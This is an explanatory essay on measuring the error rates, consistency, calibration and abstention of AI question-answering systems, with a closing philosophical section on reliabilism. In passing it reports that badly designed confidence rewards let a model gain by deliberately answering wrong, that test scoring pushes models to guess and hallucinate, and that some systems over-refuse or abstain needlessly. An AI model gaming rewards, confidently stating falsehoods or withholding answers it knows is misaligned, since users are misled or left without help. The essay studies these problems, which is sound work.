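| Questions about rare drugs | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

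A patient's question about whether ibuprofen is safe with a rare drug belongs in every row. The developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of nearly 97 percent, but the patient should worry about the 20 percent, because the drug's rarity plainly affects the answers. An even narrower class, such as rare drugs taken with common painkillers, might have a different rate.

The overall error rate is almost useless for detecting a problem with rare drugs. If the number of errors about these drugs doubled from 200 to 400, the overall rate would rise only from 3.115 to 3.135 percent. If the developer corrected all 200, the rate would still round to 3.1 percent.

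### Choosing the questions and grading the answers

A tester can measure a system's error rate in five steps:

1. Define the system and the population of questions, including the version of the model, whether it can search, and who is asking about what.
2. Draw questions at random from every class that matters.
3. Grade the answers against a source that does not depend on the system.
4. Ask each question several times and in several wordings.
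5. Report the error rate for each class, with the worst one next to the average.

Drawing at random from the whole population would not be enough. A sample of 1,000 from the million questions above would contain one question about a rare drug on average, and there would be a 37 percent chance of its containing none. The tester can instead draw 500 questions from each class and work out the overall rate by weighting. The classes must not overlap, so the million questions divide into 95 percent non-medical ones, 4.9 percent about medicine but not rare drugs, and 0.1 percent about rare drugs. If their error rates are 3, 5 and 20 percent, the overall rate is

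0.95 × 3% + 0.049 × 5% + 0.001 × 20% = 3.115%.

The weight given to each kind of question should match how often people ask it. Hospital pharmacists ask about rare drugs far more often than the public does, so a system that makes more errors on rare drugs would have a higher overall error rate in a hospital pharmacy.

Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, which he used as an objection to reliabilism, shows how grading can go wrong. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge is right. After many such observations, she concludes that the gauge is generally reliable, though her procedure could never have revealed a fault. A tester who grades a system's answers against a website that copied them from the same system does much the same thing. Using another AI model as the grader is less circular, but two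 models that learned from the same outdated textbooks may share an error.

Mistakes in grading matter more as systems improve. Suppose a system is wrong 1 percent of the time, and the grader catches every error but also rejects 2 percent of the right answers. The measured error rate will be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3 percent, and about two thirds of those apparent errors will be right answers that the grader rejected.

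### How many questions are enough

Suppose a hospital will accept a system only if it is wrong less than once in 1,000 questions. If the true error rate is e, the chance that the system gets n independent questions right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. To show at 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs enough questions to make an unbroken run of right answers unlikely at that rate:

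0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The tester therefore needs about 3,000 questions without an error. In general, the number needed is about 3 divided by the error rate the tester wants to rule out, so ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 questions. If the system makes one error, ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 questions in total. The 95 percent means that a system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would pass such a test at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. That chance also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test.

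These figures apply to each class of question separately. A hospital that wanted the same assurance about 20 classes of medical question would need to test the system on about 60,000 questions, 3,000 per class, and the system would have to answer them all correctly. For rare drugs, 3,000 distinct questions may not exist.

Asking fewer questions in more ways doesn't solve this, because the answers to similar questions are not independent. If a tester asks each question in m versions, and the correlation between errors on versions of the same question is r, then n answers carry roughly as much information about the error rate as

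n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 300 questions in ten versions each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 answers are worth only about 545. If the versions always succeed or fail together, they are worth 300.

Reporting the worst class also needs care, because a class can look bad by chance. Suppose a system is wrong 4 percent of the time in each of 20 classes, and the tester asks 50 questions in each. The chance that at least one class will show an error rate of 10 percent or more is about 63 percent. The tester should therefore retest the worst class with new questions before concluding that it is worse than the others.

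### Humanity's First Exam

Small error rates add up over repeated use. If a system is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent. For 16 times in a row, the chance is about 61 percent.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a consistency test from Google researchers, shows that real errors aren't independent. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout. The models had no tools and answered each question six times.

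From the six answers, the researchers calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be right. If c of the six are right, that chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. A model that is right five times out of six scores 5/15, or one third, so a single failure costs it a lot. Multiplying the scores for the four questions in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right. The table shows the averages for five of the models.

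| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on one try, and got all 16 tries right in 86 percent of families on average. Independent errors would have made the second figure 61 percent, but a model that fails a question often fails it every time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the first three columns are almost the same, so someone who doubts one of its answers to such a question will learn little by asking again in the same words. Asking GPT-6 Luna again is more informative, because many of its errors appear on some tries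 and not others.

Changing the question revealed more. Among the top 12 models, when a model failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it mostly failed on only one and answered the other three correctly all six times. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three had 11 in total. People checking the family had found nothing that distinguished this variant from the others. Questions that a tester would put in one class can therefore have very different error rates, which is the generality problem again. Agreement among several models is also weaker evidence for an answer than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

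People's sense of which questions are hard was also a poor guide to where the models would fail. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest skills. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on every try in 97.5 percent of families about mathematics and following procedures, compared with 69.9 percent of those about vision. A patient who types a question about warfarin may therefore be much less likely to get a wrong answer than one who uploads a photograph of a pill bottle.

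These figures don't measure everyday error rates, because the exam consists of questions likely to cause errors. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it, and chose the variants in a similar way. The exam is also fairly small. Even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would rule out only error rates above about 0.55 percent.

The comparison with people is limited as well. Four people tried each original question once, without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers kept the families where at least three succeeded. People were right 90.8 percent of the time on the remaining questions, below the best models' score on a single try. Most of their errors were probably slips. Nobody tested whether people would be more consistent than the models over 16 tries.

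The scores also depend on choices about grading and settings. The researchers counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent over 16 tries. With less computation for reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 92.4 to 74.3 percent, so a developer who chooses the lower setting to save money offers a less reliable system under the same name. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. Another model reviewed those marked wrong and flagged only about 3 percent as possibly acceptable. That review did not cover answers marked correct, so it could not find errors that the grader had accepted.

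### Seven chatbots on voting

For the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The testers used the exact wording of popular searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The questions therefore reflect what people really ask, though people may phrase a question to a chatbot differently from a search.

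*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact. The share that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline, was 5.9 percent. The 13.9 percent is an average, and a voter's risk depends on the chatbot they use. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

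An error rate can also go out of date when a developer changes the system. Philosophers call a version of this the temporality problem. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so how reliable it is to believe them depends on which years are counted. An error rate measured for Copilot in October may no longer hold in December, and the only way to find out is to test the system again.

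Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two of its earlier models on over 200 election questions, each worded three ways. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 percent of such questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95 percent. Using several wordings is good practice, but these figures only measure how often the models searched. A model that searches can still give a wrong answer, for example if the search returns last year's deadline.

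The systems also gave a refusal, an error message or no answer more often in Spanish (32 percent of voting questions) than in English (14 percent of the same questions). An error rate based only on the answers they did give would not show this difference.

Other tests in 2026 produced very different figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study of how chatbots including Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude answered questions about voting. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described a test in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news.

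| Reported by | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | All election questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner | All election questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics | Inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Nix | Voting | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Bloomberg Government | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
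| Bloomberg Government | Elections | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

These figures are compatible because the tests used different systems, dates and questions, and an answer can be incomplete without containing anything false. Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error, so a test that fails an answer for any mistake will penalize detail. An error rate for chatbots on election questions means little without the questions and the grading rule.

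### Current results on factual knowledge

Many tests of factual knowledge use short questions with one right answer, which makes grading easier. A well-known test, AA-Omniscience, rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. In October 2026, the testing company that runs it, Artificial Analysis, released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or mistaken (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

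As of November 17, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on this version and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The ranking is useful for choosing between models, but the scores don't measure how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. People ask many easy questions, and removing those from the test lowers every model's score.

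Accuracy on such a test is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, which is different from process reliability. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers only 60 and gets 55 right. The first model is more accurate, at 60 percent against 55. But 92 percent of the second model's answers are true, compared with 60 percent of the first's, so a user has much better reason to believe an answer from the second. Artificial Analysis therefore counts accuracy and the avoidance of false answers separately in its overall index of models, giving accuracy twice the weight. A hospital might reasonably reverse those weights, since a pharmacist can look up a missing answer but may not notice a false one.

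## Checking confidence and deciding when to withhold an answer

A system that would answer a pharmacist's question wrongly may still help the pharmacist avoid a mistake by saying it is only 55 percent sure or by declining to answer. Both safeguards depend on an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, and that estimate also needs testing.

### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets six right:

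| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = 5/10 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.10.

Real systems give many different confidence figures, so testers usually sort the answers into about ten bands first.

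The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of (q − c)², where q is the confidence in an answer and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90 percent adds 0.01 to the total, a wrong one at 90 percent adds 0.81, and any answer at 50 percent adds 0.25. For the ten answers, the score is

(4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.21.

Lower is better for both measures.

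### Why calibration is not knowledge

Now suppose a second system also gets six of the ten questions right, but gives 60 percent confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and its confidence gives a user no help in deciding which answers to check. Its Brier score is

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24,

which is worse than the first system's 0.21. The first system is overconfident, but most of its high figures go with right answers.

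The area under the curve (AUC) measures this ability directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first system scores 0.71 and the second scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

System A, which answers "no interaction" for every drug pair, would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer 98 percent confidence. Its Brier score would be 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, which looks excellent even though the system never detects an interaction. A tester should therefore compare a system's Brier score with a(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy, because the system would get that score by giving every answer the same calibrated confidence.

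A system can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on the questions that matter. A system that gave 97 percent confidence to each of the million questions in the earlier example would be almost perfectly calibrated overall, but it would be right on only 80 percent of the questions about rare drugs.

ECE is also a poor measure of hallucination, in which a model confidently states plausible falsehoods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives two extreme cases. A model that always gives its answers 0 percent confidence has no calibration error if they are all wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right.

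### Where the confidence figure comes from

The confidence estimate that takes the least computation is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. It works less well in free text, where different wordings of the same answer split the probability. A model that reasons before answering has also usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the final tokens look almost certain. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a method researchers still use. It shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence.

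Anyone can also ask a system to state its confidence as a percentage, but the system generates that figure as text, like the rest of its answer. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that preventing a model from using certain phrases while it reasoned changed its confidence, and that the phrases with this effect differed between models.

Another approach is to ask a question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Agreement is weaker evidence that an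 answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In Kelly and colleagues' consistency test, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures recurred on every try.

Finally, a probe can estimate confidence from the model's internal states, if the tester has access to them.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these sources on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, after ordinary training that rewarded only right answers. The researchers trained the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the paragraphs it needed. They also tested it on six other question sets.

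| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model that judges the answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The model got 37 percent of the HotpotQA questions wrong, so its stated percentages did no better than claiming complete certainty every time. The token probabilities were also far too high, but they were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA.

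Testers can recalibrate confidence figures that are too high. If answers given 95 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time, the system should report 60 percent instead. This would make the token probabilities much more useful, but it would do little for the stated percentages, because a model that reports certainty for every answer would then report 63 percent for every answer.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

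Ordinary training of this kind gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues subtracted the Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right.

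Some other penalties can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, and its stated confidence q incurs a penalty of −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, a standard way to score forecasts. A model with a 50 percent chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it stated its confidence honestly. It could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0 percent confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards did lower accuracy in practice, mostly on harder questions. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) rewards only the confidence that a model gives to an answer it has already written. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone can reduce accuracy.

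With the Brier penalty, calibration improved greatly and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers trained separate models for HotpotQA and for mathematics.

| Questions | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with Brier penalty | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets (after HotpotQA training) | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
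| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

On HotpotQA, the AUC of the stated percentages also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model had learned to do more than state its average accuracy for every question. But on the other datasets, confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 percentage points (an ECE of 0.21), and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A hospital can't assume that a model calibrated on one subject will be calibrated on another.

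The improvement also took more computation. The new model wrote 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 after ordinary training, because it analyzed its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, it wrote 113 tokens and its ECE was 0.09. In the mathematics experiment, a variant that first learned from examples of such analysis was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent without the examples.

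*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that training helped. On a difficult mathematics test, the trained models' accuracy rose with their stated confidence. Accuracy barely varied with confidence in the untrained model and most of the leading models compared, though OpenAI's models were an exception. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses a Brier-based reward, and it draws on the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

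In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the model always gave both an answer and a confidence figure, so no answers had to be withheld. Someone still has to decide what to do with an answer given at 40 percent confidence.

### What users think the system knows

One option is to leave that decision to the user, but users usually see only the text of an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from its text. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from token probabilities or P(True).

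| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The models contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but readers received little of it.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with explanations of different lengths. People were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of people's estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the models gave only the answer and their level of certainty.

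The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. People's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy in these cases and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to find a better answer. On questions where they overruled a model, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. A pharmacist who can look up a drug interaction would probably benefit more from a model that accurately says it is unsure.

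The models in these experiments are old, but people's tendency to trust a long explanation may have changed less. Some users also ignore warnings, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding a doubtful answer may be better for them.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data leaves out, an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if its training data contains no errors.

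Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. A simple program could avoid hallucinations by answering from a database and declining all other questions. The 2025 paper argues that models keep guessing because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, which is never below the 0 for "I don't know". A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays will on average get about one right and 364 wrong, and so outscore a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

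Of the ten influential tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, might give it less credit than an answer containing falsehoods. Developers who choose between models by their scores on such tests will tend to choose the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
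|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

This shows that common tests favor guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models they cause. The experiments by Damani and colleagues give some direct evidence that such incentives matter. Training on HotpotQA with a reward only for right answers barely changed the model's accuracy on the six other sets, but raised its ECE on them from 0.40 to 0.46.

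OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, points out that some questions have no answer that anyone can find, so better search would not remove the incentive to guess. Models can also give wrong answers without guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce common human misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may be confident in it, and would then answer wrongly even if the test punished guessing.

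### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

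q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t > 0,

which simplifies to q > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows what this means for an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80 percent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
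| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

An equivalent version has no penalty but gives t points for abstaining. The right value of t depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do in a given use.

If each wrong answer on SimpleQA lost one point, GPT-5-mini would score 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini would score 20.6 − 76.8 = −56.2. GPT-5-mini would then rank above o4-mini, even though o4-mini answered more questions correctly. Both would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

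The 2026 paper also tested whether the scoring rule affects which improvements look worthwhile. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The net score in the table is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Net score | Net score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
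| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For GPT-5, the check removed right answers to 7 percent of the questions and wrong answers to about 30 percent. A developer who judged the check only by accuracy would reject it for every model.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

When the question included the threshold, the four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But without the check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they were still answering too often.

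Smaller models may not use the threshold at all, even when they abstain often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points, and without it, the rate also fell slightly. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right.

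Other studies find that the wording matters. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), medical models abstained more when they were more uncertain, but adding an explicit option to abstain had a greater effect than changing the questions. Moon reports that in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), large models abstained more as the confidence threshold for answering rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions even when the threshold was 10 percent.

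A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had the models answer every question, recalibrated their P(True) figures, and kept only the answers whose recalibrated figures were above the threshold. The models answered about 47 percent of the questions correctly when they had to answer them all, and this percentage can be used to work out how many correct answers the rule withheld.

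| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Questions where a right answer was withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | about 15% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | about 33% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | about 44% |

Changing the threshold changes how often this rule withholds an answer, but at 0.9 it withholds nearly every answer the models know. The rule also depends on recalibrating with similar questions. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another that included more obscure subjects, the rule at 0.75 did worse than always abstaining.

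Training a model to abstain has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at the more lenient 0.3. At 0.75 it answered 1 percent, but this rose to more than 90 percent when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that most models trained to abstain have a single rate of answering, whatever the user needs. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that teaches models to adjust to a target in the prompt, which other researchers had tried and failed to do.

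### Does frequent abstention make a system useless?

A system that answers "I don't know" to every question never gives a wrong answer, but it helps nobody. GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 partly behaved this way in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, where each declined about half the questions or more.

Whether GPT-5-mini withheld too many answers depends on how many of them would have been right. Kalai and colleagues also told the model to make its best guess on every SimpleQA question. Its right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent of the questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. Only about 9 percent of the additional answers were right, so the model had lost little by withholding them. SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard, and the model would presumably decline far fewer everyday ones.

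A system that is bad at recognizing its own errors loses more right answers when it abstains. The system that gives 60 percent confidence to everything would answer all ten questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75, losing all six right answers along with the four wrong ones. A system with a higher AUC can withhold more of its wrong answers for each right answer it loses. To compare two systems fairly, testers should have them answer the same share of questions, because otherwise the one that answers fewer will often look more accurate.

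A system can also abstain from part of an answer. It can say that a birthday is "sometime in autumn", ask what the user meant, or explain where to find the answer, which *KGHaluBench* calls constructive abstention. A patient who asks about a rare drug is helped more by "I can't confirm that this is safe, so ask a pharmacist before taking it" than by a guess or a bare refusal.

The objection does expose a gap in the threshold rule, which gives every abstention a score of 0 even though abstaining can cause harm. If a system declines to tell a patient whether warfarin and ibuprofen interact, the patient may take both. A test of abstention should therefore include questions the system can answer reliably, and count each refusal to answer one as a failure.

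## Whether reliability without reasons is enough

Suppose a system answers questions about drug interactions correctly 99 percent of the time but can't explain why any of its answers is true. According to process reliabilism, beliefs formed this reliably are justified. Many philosophers think reliability alone isn't enough, and their best-known examples are about people.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

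In 1980, Laurence BonJour described Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable on certain subjects. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York City. But as *Spectrum Epistemology* explains, he has no evidence for or against this belief or his clairvoyance. From his own point of view the belief is just a hunch, and BonJour concluded that holding it was irrational.

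Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, from *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), is closer to a machine. A surgeon implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the result. He doesn't know about the device, is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and never checks a thermometer. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer grants that Truetemp has correct information but denies that he knows it is correct. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (2022) quotes the passage in full.

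Both examples support internalism, the view that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it. Externalists deny this. Beddor (2026) explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* why reliabilism is externalist. Vision is reliable in our world but would not be in a world full of mirages, and nobody can tell by reflection alone which kind of world they live in. So, if reliabilism is true, two people could have the same experiences while only one had justified beliefs.

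### How externalists reply

Some externalists accept that Truetemp knows the temperature. Others look for a defeater, which is something else a person believes, or has good reason to believe, that cancels the justification for a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman's belief starts out justified but has a defeater. *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* (exapologist, 2010) quotes a passage in which Alvin Plantinga said the same of Truetemp. Truetemp presumably thinks that he is built like other people and that none of them can sense the temperature this way, so he should distrust his own thoughts about it. This reply works for anyone with such background beliefs, but it works less well for Norman, because BonJour stipulated that he has no evidence against clairvoyance.

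Another suggestion is that people judge beliefs by mental lists of approved and disapproved processes, and clairvoyance is not on the approved list. That may explain why Norman's belief seems unjustified, but it doesn't show that the lists are right, and until recently nobody's list included language models.

In *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, James Beebe argues that Lehrer's story leaves out too much. A person would need a great deal of mental adjustment before a new sense worked smoothly, and a Truetemp who had adjusted would seem less like a man with a strange hunch. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* instead explains why Truetemp falls short. He never practiced sensing the temperature the way an archer practices shooting, and he shows no curiosity about his odd thoughts, although the surgery is to blame for that. By the standard of practice, a language model does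 better than Truetemp, because training repeatedly corrects its errors.

In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo objects that BonJour's arguments depend on a doubtful idea of what it takes to be a responsible believer. BonJour allowed that externalists might define some kind of knowledge or justification. But in a passage on The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* page, he insisted that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion".

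Reasons matter most when circumstances change. If Truetemp's device began to read five degrees too high, he would go on believing the temperatures it gave him, whereas someone who knew about the device could compare it with a thermometer. Reasons also help people extend what they know. A pharmacist who understands that warfarin slows clotting and that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed can work out that naproxen, a similar painkiller, is also risky to take with warfarin.

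Beddor is cautiously optimistic about combining reliabilism with evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it. Someone choosing an answering system could adopt a practical version of this by requiring both a low error rate and evidence of that rate.

### Hila's argument about chatbots

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards but fail internalist ones. Hila uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, and reflective knowledge, which also requires understanding why one's belief is reliable. Hila grants that language models have something like animal knowledge, but argues that they have no access to the reasons that make their outputs well founded and can't evaluate evidence for themselves. Hila concludes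 that the models only transmit information that people have already justified.

This conclusion is out of date. AI systems have now proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can't have been passing on someone else's justification. The proofs also contain reasons that a mathematician can follow. Hila could still reply that the systems don't understand those reasons, but that depends on what goes on inside them, which is unsettled.

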